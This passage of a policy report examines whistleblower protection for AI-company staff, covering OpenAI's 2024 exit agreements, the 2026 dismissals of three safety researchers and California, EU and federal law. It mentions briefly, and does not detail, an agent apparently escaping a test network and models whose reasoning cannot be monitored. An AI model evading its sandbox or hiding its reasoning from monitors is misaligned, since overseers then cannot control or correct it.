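A non-disclosure agreement allows criticism that reveals no secrets. An engineer can say, for example, that she no longer trusts her employer to test its products properly. A non-disparagement clause forbids such criticism and can apply even to true statements.

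Rules on handling information are the easiest to justify, because a company can't protect a secret if staff discuss it on any app they like. These rules may also be the easiest to misuse. If they are vague, or if everyone ignores them when a deadline is close, managers can find a breach by almost anyone they want to dismiss.

AI companies have unusually good reasons for secrecy. A rival that learned how a model works could save years of research, and a log like Ruth's might show an attacker how to get out of the test network. Secrecy can also improve safety. If a company finds a way to make models more capable but harder to monitor, a leak could prompt its rivals to use it too.

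Lawmakers have asked for both secrecy and openness. In the July 2024 *Letter to OpenAI* from Senator Schatz's office, five American senators asked how the company would stop foreign adversaries from stealing its models and whether it protected staff who raised concerns. They noted that OpenAI required its suppliers to forbid retaliation and provide reporting channels, and asked whether it did so itself.

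### OpenAI's exit agreements in 2024

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, left OpenAI in April 2024. He wrote that he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the time it built AGI (AI that can match people at most intellectual work). Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* lists him among eight people known for their safety concerns who had recently left.

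In May, Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign an agreement that forbade them to criticise the company for the rest of their lives or to mention that the agreement existed. Those who refused could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Sayidali and colleagues describe how Kokotajlo refused, putting nearly $2 million at risk.

These terms used equity to give OpenAI leverage over former employees. Otherwise they would have had little to fear from the company, and with no rating or promotion to lose, they should have been freer to speak than current staff. Because the agreement was secret, colleagues also couldn't tell whether a former employee kept quiet because she had signed it or because she had nothing to say.

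The decision rule from earlier in the report shows how strong the pressure was. An employee normally has to guess the chance of punishment, but here he could read it in the documents. Suppose someone in Kokotajlo's position was sure to lose $2 million and thought his criticism had a one-in-ten chance of changing anything. He would have to value that change at more than $20 million for speaking to be worth it, so most people would probably sign.

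After the Vox report, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. He said he hadn't known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. Vox then reported that his signature was on company documents that gave OpenAI similar powers, though this doesn't prove he had read them closely. Even if OpenAI never cancelled any equity, the threat could have kept people quiet, since nobody who signed had reason to test whether the company would carry it out.

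OpenAI backed down within days. It told former staff that it would not cancel their vested equity and released most of them from their non-disparagement terms. The exceptions were agreements in which both sides had promised not to criticise each other.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help because the risks they feared weren't yet illegal. They asked advanced AI companies to commit to four things:

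- Companies should not forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by withholding vested financial benefits.
- They should give current and former staff a verifiably anonymous way to take such concerns to the board, to regulators and to a suitable independent organisation.
- They should support open criticism, and let staff raise risks in public as long as they protect trade secrets.
- They should not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

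The fourth request is the hardest for a company to accept, because an employee would have to judge that the internal process had failed and couldn't undo the disclosure if she was wrong. The signatories partly addressed this by agreeing that people should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily. They also limited the request to cases where there is no adequate channel for raising concerns, so a company could make such disclosures rarer by creating one.

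Ending the non-disparagement terms didn't settle whether OpenAI's staff could talk to the government. Anonymous whistleblowers had complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets. Whistleblower Network News' *Following Whistleblower Disclosure, Senators Demand Answers from OpenAI* mentions the complaint and senators' concern that employee agreements may have discouraged reports to regulators. In August 2024 Republican Senator Chuck Grassley asked Altman for documents showing what the company had changed, a request that Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024) describes as a sign of growing pressure from both parties. Grassley was right to ask for them, because a former employee deciding whether to speak has to rely on what she signed.

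OpenAI has since published its policy on raising concerns and set up an anonymous line, which partly meets the second request, but staff still can't use the line to reach the board directly. The pressure on people who leave seems much weaker than it was in early 2024. Later disputes at OpenAI have mostly concerned people who still worked there.

### The dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers. One of the newspaper's reporters then named them as Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI accused them of sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. In its first statement, quoted in Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*, OpenAI said that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures".

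The later Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times gives the fullest account of what came before. All three researchers wanted future models to keep writing out their reasoning so that people could still monitor it. That summer, staff at several AI companies were discussing new designs that would reason for longer while writing less down. Ryan Greenblatt, then Redwood Research's chief scientist, wrote a proposal asking companies to avoid such designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI chat channel whose two dozen members included the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

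By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He also says that OpenAI authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about it, and that he then gave Greenblatt a copy without company secrets.

Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. He argued inside the company that METR would get too little access. Mia Glaese, the vice-president for research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing OpenAI's intellectual property. METR had hired Greenblatt to help read the logs, and Korbak talked with him on OpenAI's chat system and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

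On 1 September the news site The Information claimed that OpenAI's latest model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but left less of its reasoning visible. Pachocki called the reporting "confused", but also said publicly that he worried about starting a race towards models that nobody could monitor. Within weeks, OpenAI told staff it was investigating the leak.

Security staff called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. They found that some of the researchers had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to delete messages automatically. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. A week later, OpenAI summoned the three to simultaneous meetings at 2 p.m. and dismissed them.

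### What the researchers and OpenAI say

On 8 October the researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. The table draws on the letter, their posts and what OpenAI told the Journal.

| Researcher | Reason they say OpenAI gave | Their answer | OpenAI's public comment on that reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | He communicated with METR through unsanctioned channels | Talking to METR was his job, and OpenAI was still writing its rules for the investigation | It hadn't approved Signal, but this wasn't the only reason |
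| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety groups | He removed sensitive details and kept his managers informed | The same comment about Signal |
| Wang | She repeatedly accessed an executive's email | She had been given access for recruiting, had asked IT to end it, and opened a sensitive email by accident | It had no problem with the access itself |

All three deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside OpenAI or being The Information's source, and say the article harmed their efforts to get companies to agree on limits. Greenblatt also denies leaking to The Information. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak said he had spent months warning that the company was losing the ability to monitor what agents think, and that he believed it dismissed him for these warnings.

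OpenAI's research leaders replied on 9 October. They said a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a significant breach of trust beyond anything in the researchers' letter. They denied that the company had ever dismissed anyone for raising concerns. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* gives the statement at length, including their remark that they usually keep employment matters private.

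OpenAI said in KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, an NPR report, that the three had broken its policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. It didn't describe the other violations. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press report, also notes that OpenAI didn't give more specific reasons.

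The researchers say OpenAI was developing its policies during the Hugging Face investigation, because it had never done anything like it. OpenAI says the policies were clear. A dated copy of the rules would do much to settle the disagreement. It is also unclear whether Balesni's permission to talk to Greenblatt covered sending him a document or using Signal.

Wang's case should be the easiest to check. The email system may have recorded how many of the executive's messages she opened and when. If she opened one by accident and reported it within minutes, as she says, her mistake resembles Priya's mistyping of an address, and dismissing her would be hard to reconcile with OpenAI's claim to be "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes. If she went back to the inbox repeatedly and deliberately, the company has strong grounds for dismissing her. OpenAI says the access wasn't the problem but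 hasn't publicly said what the problem was.

### What the public evidence can settle

Neither side seems to dispute that the three worked on safety and had raised concerns inside the company, or that OpenAI dismissed them together after an investigation that included their phones. OpenAI also says it agrees with their letter's recommendations to admit outside auditors, keep models' reasoning readable and let safety researchers talk openly with outsiders.

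The public evidence doesn't show whether any secret left the company, who spoke to The Information, or what the further breach was. It also doesn't show who decided on the dismissals, or whether other employees kept their jobs after doing similar things.

According to the researchers' own letter, 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition that summer for slower AI development, and Wang had coined its central term, "pacing". There is no sign that OpenAI dismissed the signatories as a group, so speaking out can't have been enough by itself to lead to dismissal, which counts against the simplest version of the researchers' case. But the three had also pressed the company on particular model designs and on how much outsiders could see, and granting those requests could have harmed its interests.

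The company's silence is also ambiguous. OpenAI may be protecting a colleague or a technical secret, and its lawyers may have advised it to say little. These are better reasons for not telling the public than for not telling the people it dismissed. Balesni invited OpenAI to write to the three with any specific concerns, and said he expected it wouldn't, because the dismissals were "pretextual". If the accusations were true, a private letter would have revealed nothing new to the three, though they could have used it in a lawsuit.

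### Colleagues and Congress

Wang and Balesni share Korbak's worry that former colleagues are now afraid to speak. Wang wrote that the message to those who remain is that they "could be next, without being told why". OpenAI says its staff argue about safety every day, often in highly critical terms. Both claims could be true, because staff may still argue in meetings but no longer write to METR. Nobody has published a survey or count showing how far behaviour has changed, and the reports of fear come from the people OpenAI dismissed.

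Uncertainty about why a colleague was dismissed could itself cause much of the harm. Employees who have heard only that he spoke to evaluators in the wrong way don't know what to avoid, so they may stop speaking to evaluators at all. If they knew he was dismissed for sending a secret design to a rival, they could avoid doing that.

Korbak also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. OpenAI has not pulled back entirely, since it signed up METR and other outside groups in November. But METR's first task is to study misaligned behaviour in one large training run, which thezvi notes is narrower than the survey METR had proposed.

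On 29 October, twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas wrote to Altman about the "apparent whistleblowers". Constantin (2026) reports in *Twenty House Democrats press OpenAI over fired safety researchers* that they asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies, and asked it to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. The letter contained 11 sets of questions, with answers due by 13 November.

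The lawmakers had some reason to ask precise questions. They complained that OpenAI's reply to an earlier letter from Casar, on 31 August, had not mentioned the two employees who warned executives about monitoring months before the break-in. Their new letter couldn't compel an answer, and OpenAI doesn't appear to have replied publicly by late November. No lawsuit by the three researchers seems to have become public either.

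California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the safety of its tests, not over the three dismissals. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) describes claims of public nuisance and unfair competition, which no court has yet ruled on. The case might still reveal documents about how executives treated warnings.

### Other disputed dismissals

OpenAI had previously dismissed two safety researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks. The dismissals, in April 2024, followed an internal investigation. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*, which relies on reporting by The Information, says it was unclear what they were supposed to have leaked.

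Aschenbrenner gave his account two months later in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said the supposed leak was a document of ideas about safety and security that he had shared with three outside researchers after removing anything sensitive. He said that when he asked what had been confidential, OpenAI pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028. He also said he had earlier received a formal warning for sending board members a memo about weak security, and that OpenAI told him the memo was a major reason for his dismissal. OpenAI said the concerns he raised had not led to his dismissal.

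Aschenbrenner's account closely resembles Balesni's. Both men say they removed the secrets before sharing a safety document with outsiders, but Aschenbrenner named the line he says the company objected to. Readers can't check an unspecified "breach of trust", but they can ask whether a planning date was really a secret and whether OpenAI executives had said similar things in public.

In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive. She had warned that a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT would harm users and that the company's safeguards against child exploitation weren't effective enough, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *OpenAI Recklessness Shows Need for State AI Laws* (2026) by Demand Progress, a group that campaigns for tighter regulation of AI. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee and that the dismissal had nothing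 to do with her warnings. She denies discriminating against anyone.

Here the alleged breach is unrelated to the warning, so it should in principle be easier to tell which of the two led to her dismissal. It would help to know whether the complaint came before or after she opposed the product, and how OpenAI treated other executives who faced similar complaints. But the company also owes confidentiality to the man who may have been wronged, so outsiders may never learn this. Sayidali et al. argue that almost nobody in her position could prove retaliation, and that coworkers notice this.

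Devin Kim, a former engineer at xAI, sued the company and SpaceX in June 2026, alleging that xAI fired him for repeatedly warning leaders about its chatbot, Grok. iTech Post's *Former xAI Engineer Sues After Allegedly Being Fired* (2026), citing TechCrunch and Reuters, reports that he was due to discuss some of his concerns internally before his employment ended. When the article appeared, xAI had not publicly answered the specific allegations in detail, and no court had ruled on them. Unlike the disputes at OpenAI, this one may allow a court to make both sides produce their records.

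### Separating a real breach from a pretext

Suppose Ruth's company says it dismissed her for sending the eleven log lines to an outside evaluator. She did send them, and the rules forbade it, but that doesn't show why the company dismissed her. One test is whether it would also have dismissed an engineer who sent out something equally sensitive but had never embarrassed anyone. If so, the breach was probably the real reason. If the company would only have reminded him of the rules, Ruth lost her job because of her warning, even though she broke a rule.

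Nobody can observe that other engineer, so courts and investigators look for indirect evidence. Laws differ on how much each side has to prove, but similar kinds of evidence tend to matter.

A dismissal soon after a warning looks suspicious, but less so if the person gives warnings often. Timing is therefore weakest as evidence of retaliation when the person's job is to find risks. Suppose an engineer has raised one safety concern in three years. If the company dismissed her for an unrelated reason, there was about a one-in-36 chance that the dismissal would fall in the month after her concern. But a safety researcher who raises a concern every fortnight will always have raised one in the two weeks before her dismissal, whatever the reason for it.

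The order of events is often more useful evidence than the number of days between them. In *Clark County School District v. Breeden* (2001), a case under American discrimination law, the Supreme Court held that it is not evidence of retaliation when an employer goes ahead with a step it was already considering. A dated record of such plans from before the warning can therefore protect a company. At OpenAI, the phone checks followed the article in The Information within weeks, which fits the company's account of a leak investigation, but they also followed months of argument about monitoring, which fits the researchers' account. Kim's alleged internal discussion would be stronger evidence than either sequence if he can show that the people who dismissed him knew about it and had not already planned to dismiss him.

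A written reason for dismissal is harder to change later than a spoken one, even if it is false. If a dismissal letter states that an engineer sent a named file to a named person on 4 August, she can produce evidence that she had permission to send it. A judge can also notice if the company later gives a different explanation. In *Reeves v. Sanderson Plumbing Products* (2000), an age-discrimination case, the Supreme Court held that a jury may infer an unlawful motive when it finds the employer's explanation false, though it doesn't have to.

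OpenAI's account is weakest here. Korbak says the company gave him a single reason, verbally, with no details of what he had said or when. OpenAI later told the press about further violations. Its general explanation stayed the same, and the further violations may concern one of the others, so it didn't quite change its story. But the company can still fill in the details later, which a specific letter on the day would have prevented.

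A company that dismisses one person for using Signal should be able to show that it dismisses others for the same thing. Whom it investigates also matters. Suppose 120 of a company's 400 researchers have used an unapproved app to talk to outsiders. Investigators check the phones of ten researchers who have criticised the company and find that three of them used the app. If the company dismisses those three, each dismissal rests on a real breach, and the company can truthfully say that it dismissed everyone it caught. But the other 117 keep their jobs because investigators didn't check their phones.

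OpenAI's investigators also questioned people other than the three researchers. It would be useful to know how the company chose them, how many had used Signal, and what happened to them. The researchers' case would look much weaker if ten others with no record of criticism had handed over their phones and five had lost their jobs for the same conduct, and much stronger if others had received only a warning for it. Investigators may still have good reasons to begin with a small group, since only some staff knew about the designs in the leaked article.

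**Independent review.** A reviewer from outside the dispute, bound to secrecy, could read the sensitive document that the public can't see, compare it with the rules in force at the time and tell both sides whether it contained a secret. The reviewer should report to board members who had no part in the decision, and the dismissed employee should be able to respond to the evidence. A company could also require this review before it dismisses anyone who has recently raised a safety concern, and suspend the person on full pay in the meantime. That would delay some deserved dismissals, but probably too few to do much harm.

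A review can also fail because witnesses don't trust it. After OpenAI's board removed Altman in 2023 and then took him back, investigators examined the events. Transformer cites a Washington Post report that employees had no confidential way to share relevant information with the investigators. This would be a serious flaw in a retaliation dispute, because the colleagues who know how managers normally enforce a rule still work for those managers.

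A reviewer could count the emails that Wang opened, find out what Balesni had permission to share, and establish which rules applied to Korbak in August. The deleted Signal messages would be harder to assess. Korbak calls disappearing messages a basic security practice, but an investigator could just as reasonably see them as a way to hide a leak. If the messages are gone, neither OpenAI nor the three researchers can use them to prove whether secrets were given away.

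## What the law protects

An investigation may show why a company dismissed someone, but whether the dismissal was unlawful depends on what the law protects. A protected disclosure is a report that meets the conditions set by a law, which makes it unlawful to punish the person who made it. If an American employee's report doesn't meet any law's conditions, her employer can usually dismiss her for it legally, because in most American jobs either side can end the employment at any time for almost any reason.

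### The parts of a whistleblower law

Whistleblower laws differ mainly in how they answer six questions:

- Who can claim protection?
- What may they report?
- Whom may they tell?
- How sure must they be?
- Who has to prove what, if the employer denies retaliating?
- What does someone who wins receive?

An employee needs a good answer to all six questions. A law that offers generous compensation won't help her if it doesn't cover the danger she reported.

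Ruth does well on most of them. She is an employee, and many laws protect reports to a manager. She doesn't need proof, because the usual standard is a reasonable belief. Ganz and Koch define this as what a reasonable person with similar expertise would believe in the same circumstances. This definition helps specialists, whose worries can look odd to a judge, but it also holds them to a higher standard. If any network engineer would have recognised the eleven connections as routine software updates, Ruth's belief might not be reasonable.

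The second question is the difficult one for her. Many whistleblower laws protect only reports of lawbreaking, and as far as she knows, no law required anyone to read that mailbox.

Proof matters most when a company gives another reason for punishing someone. Ganz and Koch recommend a two-step test that several American laws already use. Suppose Ruth gets the worst rating of her career and sues. She must first show that her email probably contributed to the rating, even if other things did too. The company must then show by "clear and convincing" evidence that it would have given her the same rating anyway.

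Suppose a judge accepts that the email played a part but thinks there is a 60 percent chance that Ruth would have received the rating anyway. The company would win under the ordinary civil standard, which requires only that its account be more likely than not. It would probably lose under the two-step test, because courts require much more than 60 percent before they call evidence clear and convincing. The two-step test therefore puts most of the risk of missing evidence on the company, which usually holds the records.

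### California's general law

Most companies that build the most capable AI models have their headquarters in California. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* calls section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code the most important existing protection for their staff. The section protects any employee in the state who reports what they have reasonable cause to believe is a violation of a federal, state or local law or regulation. The report can go to a government agency, a superior, or a colleague with the authority to investigate or correct the problem.

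*Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a reference guide for staff at AI companies, quotes the section at length. The section applies "regardless of whether disclosing the information is part of the employee's job duties", so a company can't argue that a safety tester's report is unprotected because reporting was part of her job. It also protects someone the employer wrongly believes made a report. If Ruth's manager blamed a colleague for her anonymous warning and punished him, the colleague could have a claim even though he had reported nothing.

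A 2023 amendment, SB 497, made cases easier to start by presuming retaliation if an employer punishes someone within 90 days of a protected report, unless the employer rebuts it. CalCPA's *Don't Labor Under New Laws* (2024) reports that the maximum civil penalty is now $10,000 per employee for each violation. That is a modest sum in this industry. Ganz and Koch cite self-reported figures that put median pay for engineers at Anthropic at about $557,000 a year, so the penalty is less than a week's pay for such an engineer. An employee who wins can also recover what she lost, which is usually worth far more.

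Section 1102.5 doesn't cover dangers that break no law. LawAI gives the example of a company whose own tests show that, with a little effort, users can get a model to help them make biological weapons. If the company releases the model anyway and no law forbids it, the section doesn't protect a tester who tells the government.

### SB 53

California passed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, partly to fill that gap. It became law on 29 September 2025, according to LegiScan's *Legislative Research*, and took effect at the start of 2026. It applies to developers that have trained or begun to train a model using at least 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year count as large developers and have extra duties.

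The law protects only "covered employees." Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) explains that these are employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which include injuries or deaths after someone steals a model or the company loses control of it. A researcher who tests models for dangerous abilities would qualify. Ruth, who found the mailbox by chance, may not qualify if her job is to write software for the agent. People who discover a hazard outside their own work are therefore the most likely to be unprotected. LawAI describes an earlier draft that would have covered contractors too, but the enacted law covers only employees.

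A covered employee can report a breach of SB 53 itself or a "specific and substantial" danger to the public that arises from a catastrophic risk, even if no breach is involved. But Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* (2026), an article by two whistleblower lawyers, points out that the threshold for a catastrophic risk is high. It must be a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than a billion dollars of damage.

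The harm must also come about in one of a few listed ways, such as help with biological weapons, an autonomous cyberattack, or a model escaping its developer's control. A model that gave advice on making conventional explosives wouldn't fit, however many people it endangered. Ruth's agent might have escaped its developer's control, but she would also need reasonable grounds to think it could cause harm on that scale, and eleven log lines are weak evidence of that.

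| Question | Section 1102.5 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who? | Any employee in California | Employees of frontier developers who work on the risk of critical safety incidents |
| What? | A violation of any law or regulation | A danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 |
| To whom? | Any government agency, a superior, or a colleague who can investigate | The state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or another covered employee who can investigate |
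| How sure? | Reasonable cause to believe it | Reasonable cause, but only good faith for the anonymous channel |
| Who proves what? | The two-step test, with a presumption for the first 90 days | The two-step test |
| What remedy? | Lost pay and other damages, legal fees, and a penalty of up to $10,000 | Court orders to stop the retaliation, and legal fees |

The differences in the last row are important. The two lawyers object that, unlike other California laws, SB 53 doesn't expressly let a whistleblower recover lost pay or compensation for distress. Their firm represents whistleblowers, so it has an interest in larger awards, but the objection seems fair. An order giving an engineer her job back helps her little if she has already had to move to another city for work. If her report also concerned a legal violation, she could sue under section 1102.5 as well.

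Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports. An employee can use it if she believes in good faith that there is a catastrophic danger or a breach of SB 53. The company must tell her each month how its investigation is going and what it has done. Every quarter, it must share reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any who are accused in a report.

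Good faith is easier to show than reasonable cause. An engineer with a sincere but poorly supported fear can use the channel, but she may not have enough evidence to be protected from her manager if he works out who she is. The channel is also slow for someone in Ruth's position, since the company could meet its duty by sending her the first update three weeks after the release.

### How a published promise becomes a legal duty

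SB 53 may help Ruth more through its other provisions. Each large developer must publish a framework that describes how it manages catastrophic risk, and must follow it. Each violation can cost the developer up to $1 million. Breaking a published safety promise therefore violates state law, and section 1102.5 protects any employee in California who reports it.

Suppose Ruth works for a large developer that promises in its published framework to have a person monitor every hacking exercise. Leaving the mailbox unread then looks like a breach, and Ruth's email to her manager is probably a protected disclosure, regardless of her job title or how small the danger turns out to be. If the promise appears only in an internal test plan, she may have no protection under either law. An engineer should therefore read her employer's framework before reporting a risk.

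A company can avoid this by promising less. Staff have much less to cite if a framework commits to "appropriate monitoring" than if it commits to stopping a test when nobody is watching. SB 53 also forbids misleading statements, but a company can't mislead anyone about how it monitors its tests if it says nothing about this in public.

The text of SB 53 that Kodama and Chen quote bans rules and contracts that keep a covered employee from reporting to the people on the law's list. This is narrower than Bloomberg Government's account, which also credits the law with banning confidentiality agreements that would stop staff from speaking publicly. The list doesn't include journalists, outside evaluators or California's Office of Emergency Services, although companies must send their own incident reports to that office. An employee could, however, report a violation to the office under section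 1102.5.

### Simpler laws in other states

Illinois protects any employee who believes in good faith that an activity of their employer poses a "substantial and specific danger to employees, public health, or safety". The law doesn't list the ways the harm must come about or set a minimum number of deaths, and the employee doesn't have to work on risk. New York also protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, including reports to a supervisor.

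Ruth would therefore probably be better off under these general laws than under SB 53, which California's legislators wrote for her industry. LawAI suggests that they drafted it to minimise controversy. New York's law on frontier AI, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Kodama and Chen describe it as close to SB 53, though it gives companies 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days.

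### The European rules

The EU's whistleblower directive covers more people than any of these American laws, including job applicants, volunteers, shareholders and colleagues who help someone who reports. Companies with at least 50 workers generally need an internal reporting channel. They have to acknowledge a report within seven days and say within three months what they have done about it. If a person who reported is later harmed at work, the court presumes retaliation, with no 90-day limit, and the employer has to show that it had good reasons.

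The directive covers only breaches of EU law in certain areas. Article 87 of the AI Act extends it to breaches of that act. According to Kodama and Chen, staff whose contracts fall under EU law gain this protection in August 2026.

The EU changed the act's timetable just before then. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) explains that the amendments postpone the duties for high-risk AI systems, some to December 2027 and others to August 2028. The postponement concerns those duties, so the whistleblower protection still appears to start in August 2026. But an engineer who finds that a high-risk hiring tool was never properly tested has no breach to report until the testing duty applies.

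Staff who work on the largest general-purpose models are in a better position, because their developers have broad legal duties to assess and reduce systemic risks. Ruth, in Munich, could argue that running hacking exercises with nobody watching breaches such a duty. Her employer could reply that the act exempts models used only for research and development before they reach the market. No court has decided how this exemption applies to the final tests before a release.

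Many developers have also signed the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary way of showing that they comply with the act. Signatories promise not to retaliate against anyone who gives the authorities information about systemic risks that the person reasonably believes to be true. The promise expressly covers negative evaluations and hostile treatment, and the person doesn't have to identify a breach. But it applies only to reports to the authorities, so Ruth, who emailed her manager, would have to rely on the code's more general commitment to let staff challenge decisions about risk. The code doesn't itself give employees a right to sue, so they would also have to hope that the Commission enforced it.

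In November 2025, the European AI Office, which supervises these models, opened an online tool that takes anonymous reports. Article 87's protection began about nine months later. Until then, people who used the tool could withhold their names, but the AI Act did not protect them if their employers identified them.

Unusually, the directive also protects some people who go public. They qualify if they have already told the authorities and seen no suitable action in time, or if they reasonably believe that the public faces an imminent danger. Someone with nine days before a release might meet the second condition, but she could lose her job if a judge disagreed that the danger was imminent.

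### The federal patchwork in the United States

No general federal law protects private-sector whistleblowers in the United States. Congress has passed laws for particular industries and subjects, so railway workers and people who process food have specific protections that AI engineers lack. The laws against securities fraud protect an AI engineer only if her warning about a risk also concerns the deception of investors.

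The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects employees of publicly traded companies, and of some of their contractors, who report suspected fraud or violations of Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rules. A report to a supervisor is enough. Suppose Ruth worked for a publicly traded company that had told investors a person monitored every test. Her email might be protected if that statement was important enough to mislead them. If the company had told investors nothing about its tests, she would find it very hard to show that the email was about fraud.

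The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 added larger remedies. A whistleblower can sue in federal court without first complaining to the Labor Department, and can receive double back pay after winning. The act also set up awards of 10 to 30 percent of what the government collects when a tip leads to penalties above $1 million.

The Supreme Court limited who can use the Dodd-Frank protection in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018). Paul Somers, a vice-president at a property company, said that his employer had dismissed him after he reported suspected securities violations to senior managers. He hadn't told the SEC. The Court held unanimously that Dodd-Frank defines a whistleblower as someone who has reported to the SEC, so the act didn't protect him.

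Sarbanes-Oxley still covers internal reports like his, but its remedies are smaller, and the employee has only 180 days to file a complaint. Because the ruling leaves employees who tell only their managers with less protection, well-advised employees have a reason to write to the SEC first, or at least on the same day. The EU directive, by contrast, encourages employees to report internally first.

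An SEC rule also prohibits any action to impede someone from contacting SEC staff about a possible securities violation, including enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The rule applies to private companies as well as listed ones, and the anonymous complaint about OpenAI's exit agreements relied on it. It does not protect a former employee who wants to warn a journalist or a safety institute.

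Agency rules and guidance are also easier to undo than laws. In 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau warned financial firms that very broad confidentiality agreements could violate their industry's whistleblower law, but it later withdrew the guidance. After a debate in May, the Senate rejected Senator Peter Welch's motion to take up a challenge to that withdrawal (Congress.wiki, *Record*, 2026).

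### Murray v. UBS

Sarbanes-Oxley uses the two-step test of proof, and the Supreme Court explained the first step in *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024). Trevor Murray wrote research for UBS on bonds backed by commercial mortgages and had to certify that it reflected his own views. He told his supervisor that two leaders of the trading desk were pressing him to slant it. UBS dismissed him soon afterwards, in 2012. A jury found for him, but an appeals court overturned the verdict because the judge hadn't told the jurors that Murray had to prove UBS acted with "retaliatory intent".

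The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. An employee has to show that his report contributed to the dismissal, but not that anyone bore him ill will. This matters because many managers who punish employees for raising concerns don't think of it as punishment. A manager might take Ruth off the release team after her email because he sincerely believes she would be happier somewhere less stressful. He would still have moved her because of the email, and under a law with this test, that would be enough for the first step of her case.

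In February 2025, 13 years after Murray's dismissal, the same appeals court set aside his verdict again, by two votes to one, and ordered a new trial. The trial judge had told jurors that a contributing factor was anything that "tended to affect in any way" the decision to dismiss him, and the majority thought the words "tended to" made this too easy to prove. The legal test is favourable to employees, but Murray's case shows that they might wait more than a decade for any money.

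### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

A bill in Congress would create a federal law specifically to protect AI staff. It has sponsors from both parties, led by Republican Chuck Grassley, and a companion bill in the House from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Ted Lieu (Senator Coons's office, 2025).

The text of the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* covers current and former employees and contractors. It protects three kinds of report:

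- a violation of federal law connected with developing or using AI
- a security weakness that could let someone steal advanced AI technology
- a failure "to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security

People could report to a regulator, the attorney general, a law enforcement agency, a member of Congress or someone inside the company. The bill would protect internal reports from the start, so the problem in *Digital Realty* wouldn't arise. It also borrows the test of proof that the Supreme Court explained in *Murray*. An employee would complain first to the Labor Department and could go to court if the department hadn't decided within 180 days. If she won, she would get her job back, along with double back pay and other damages, including legal fees. No contract could waive these rights or force her into private arbitration.

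This bill would suit Ruth much better than SB 53 does. It doesn't limit protection to people who work on risk, and it sets no minimum number of deaths. But the phrase "failure to appropriately respond" might cause trouble for the first person to notice a danger. Until Ruth writes to her manager, nobody in authority knows about the eleven connections, so the company could say it hadn't yet failed to respond to anything. She could answer that leaving the alerts unread for six weeks was a failure to respond, and the bill requires only that she reasonably believe this. A clearer bill would protect reports of the danger itself.

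The bill's list of recipients also leaves out journalists and outside evaluators such as METR, to whom AI staff might turn. The bill therefore wouldn't directly settle a dispute like the one over the OpenAI researchers' contact with outside safety groups, unless the researchers had raised the same concerns with someone on the list and could show that they lost their jobs for doing so.

**Progress in Congress.** Senator Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025, and it went to the Senate's Health, Education, Labor and Pensions Committee. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Grassley's office, describes a letter in which 22 groups urged the committee's chairman to support the bill. The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that Grassley tried in late September 2026 to pass it by unanimous consent, a fast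 procedure that skips the usual votes.

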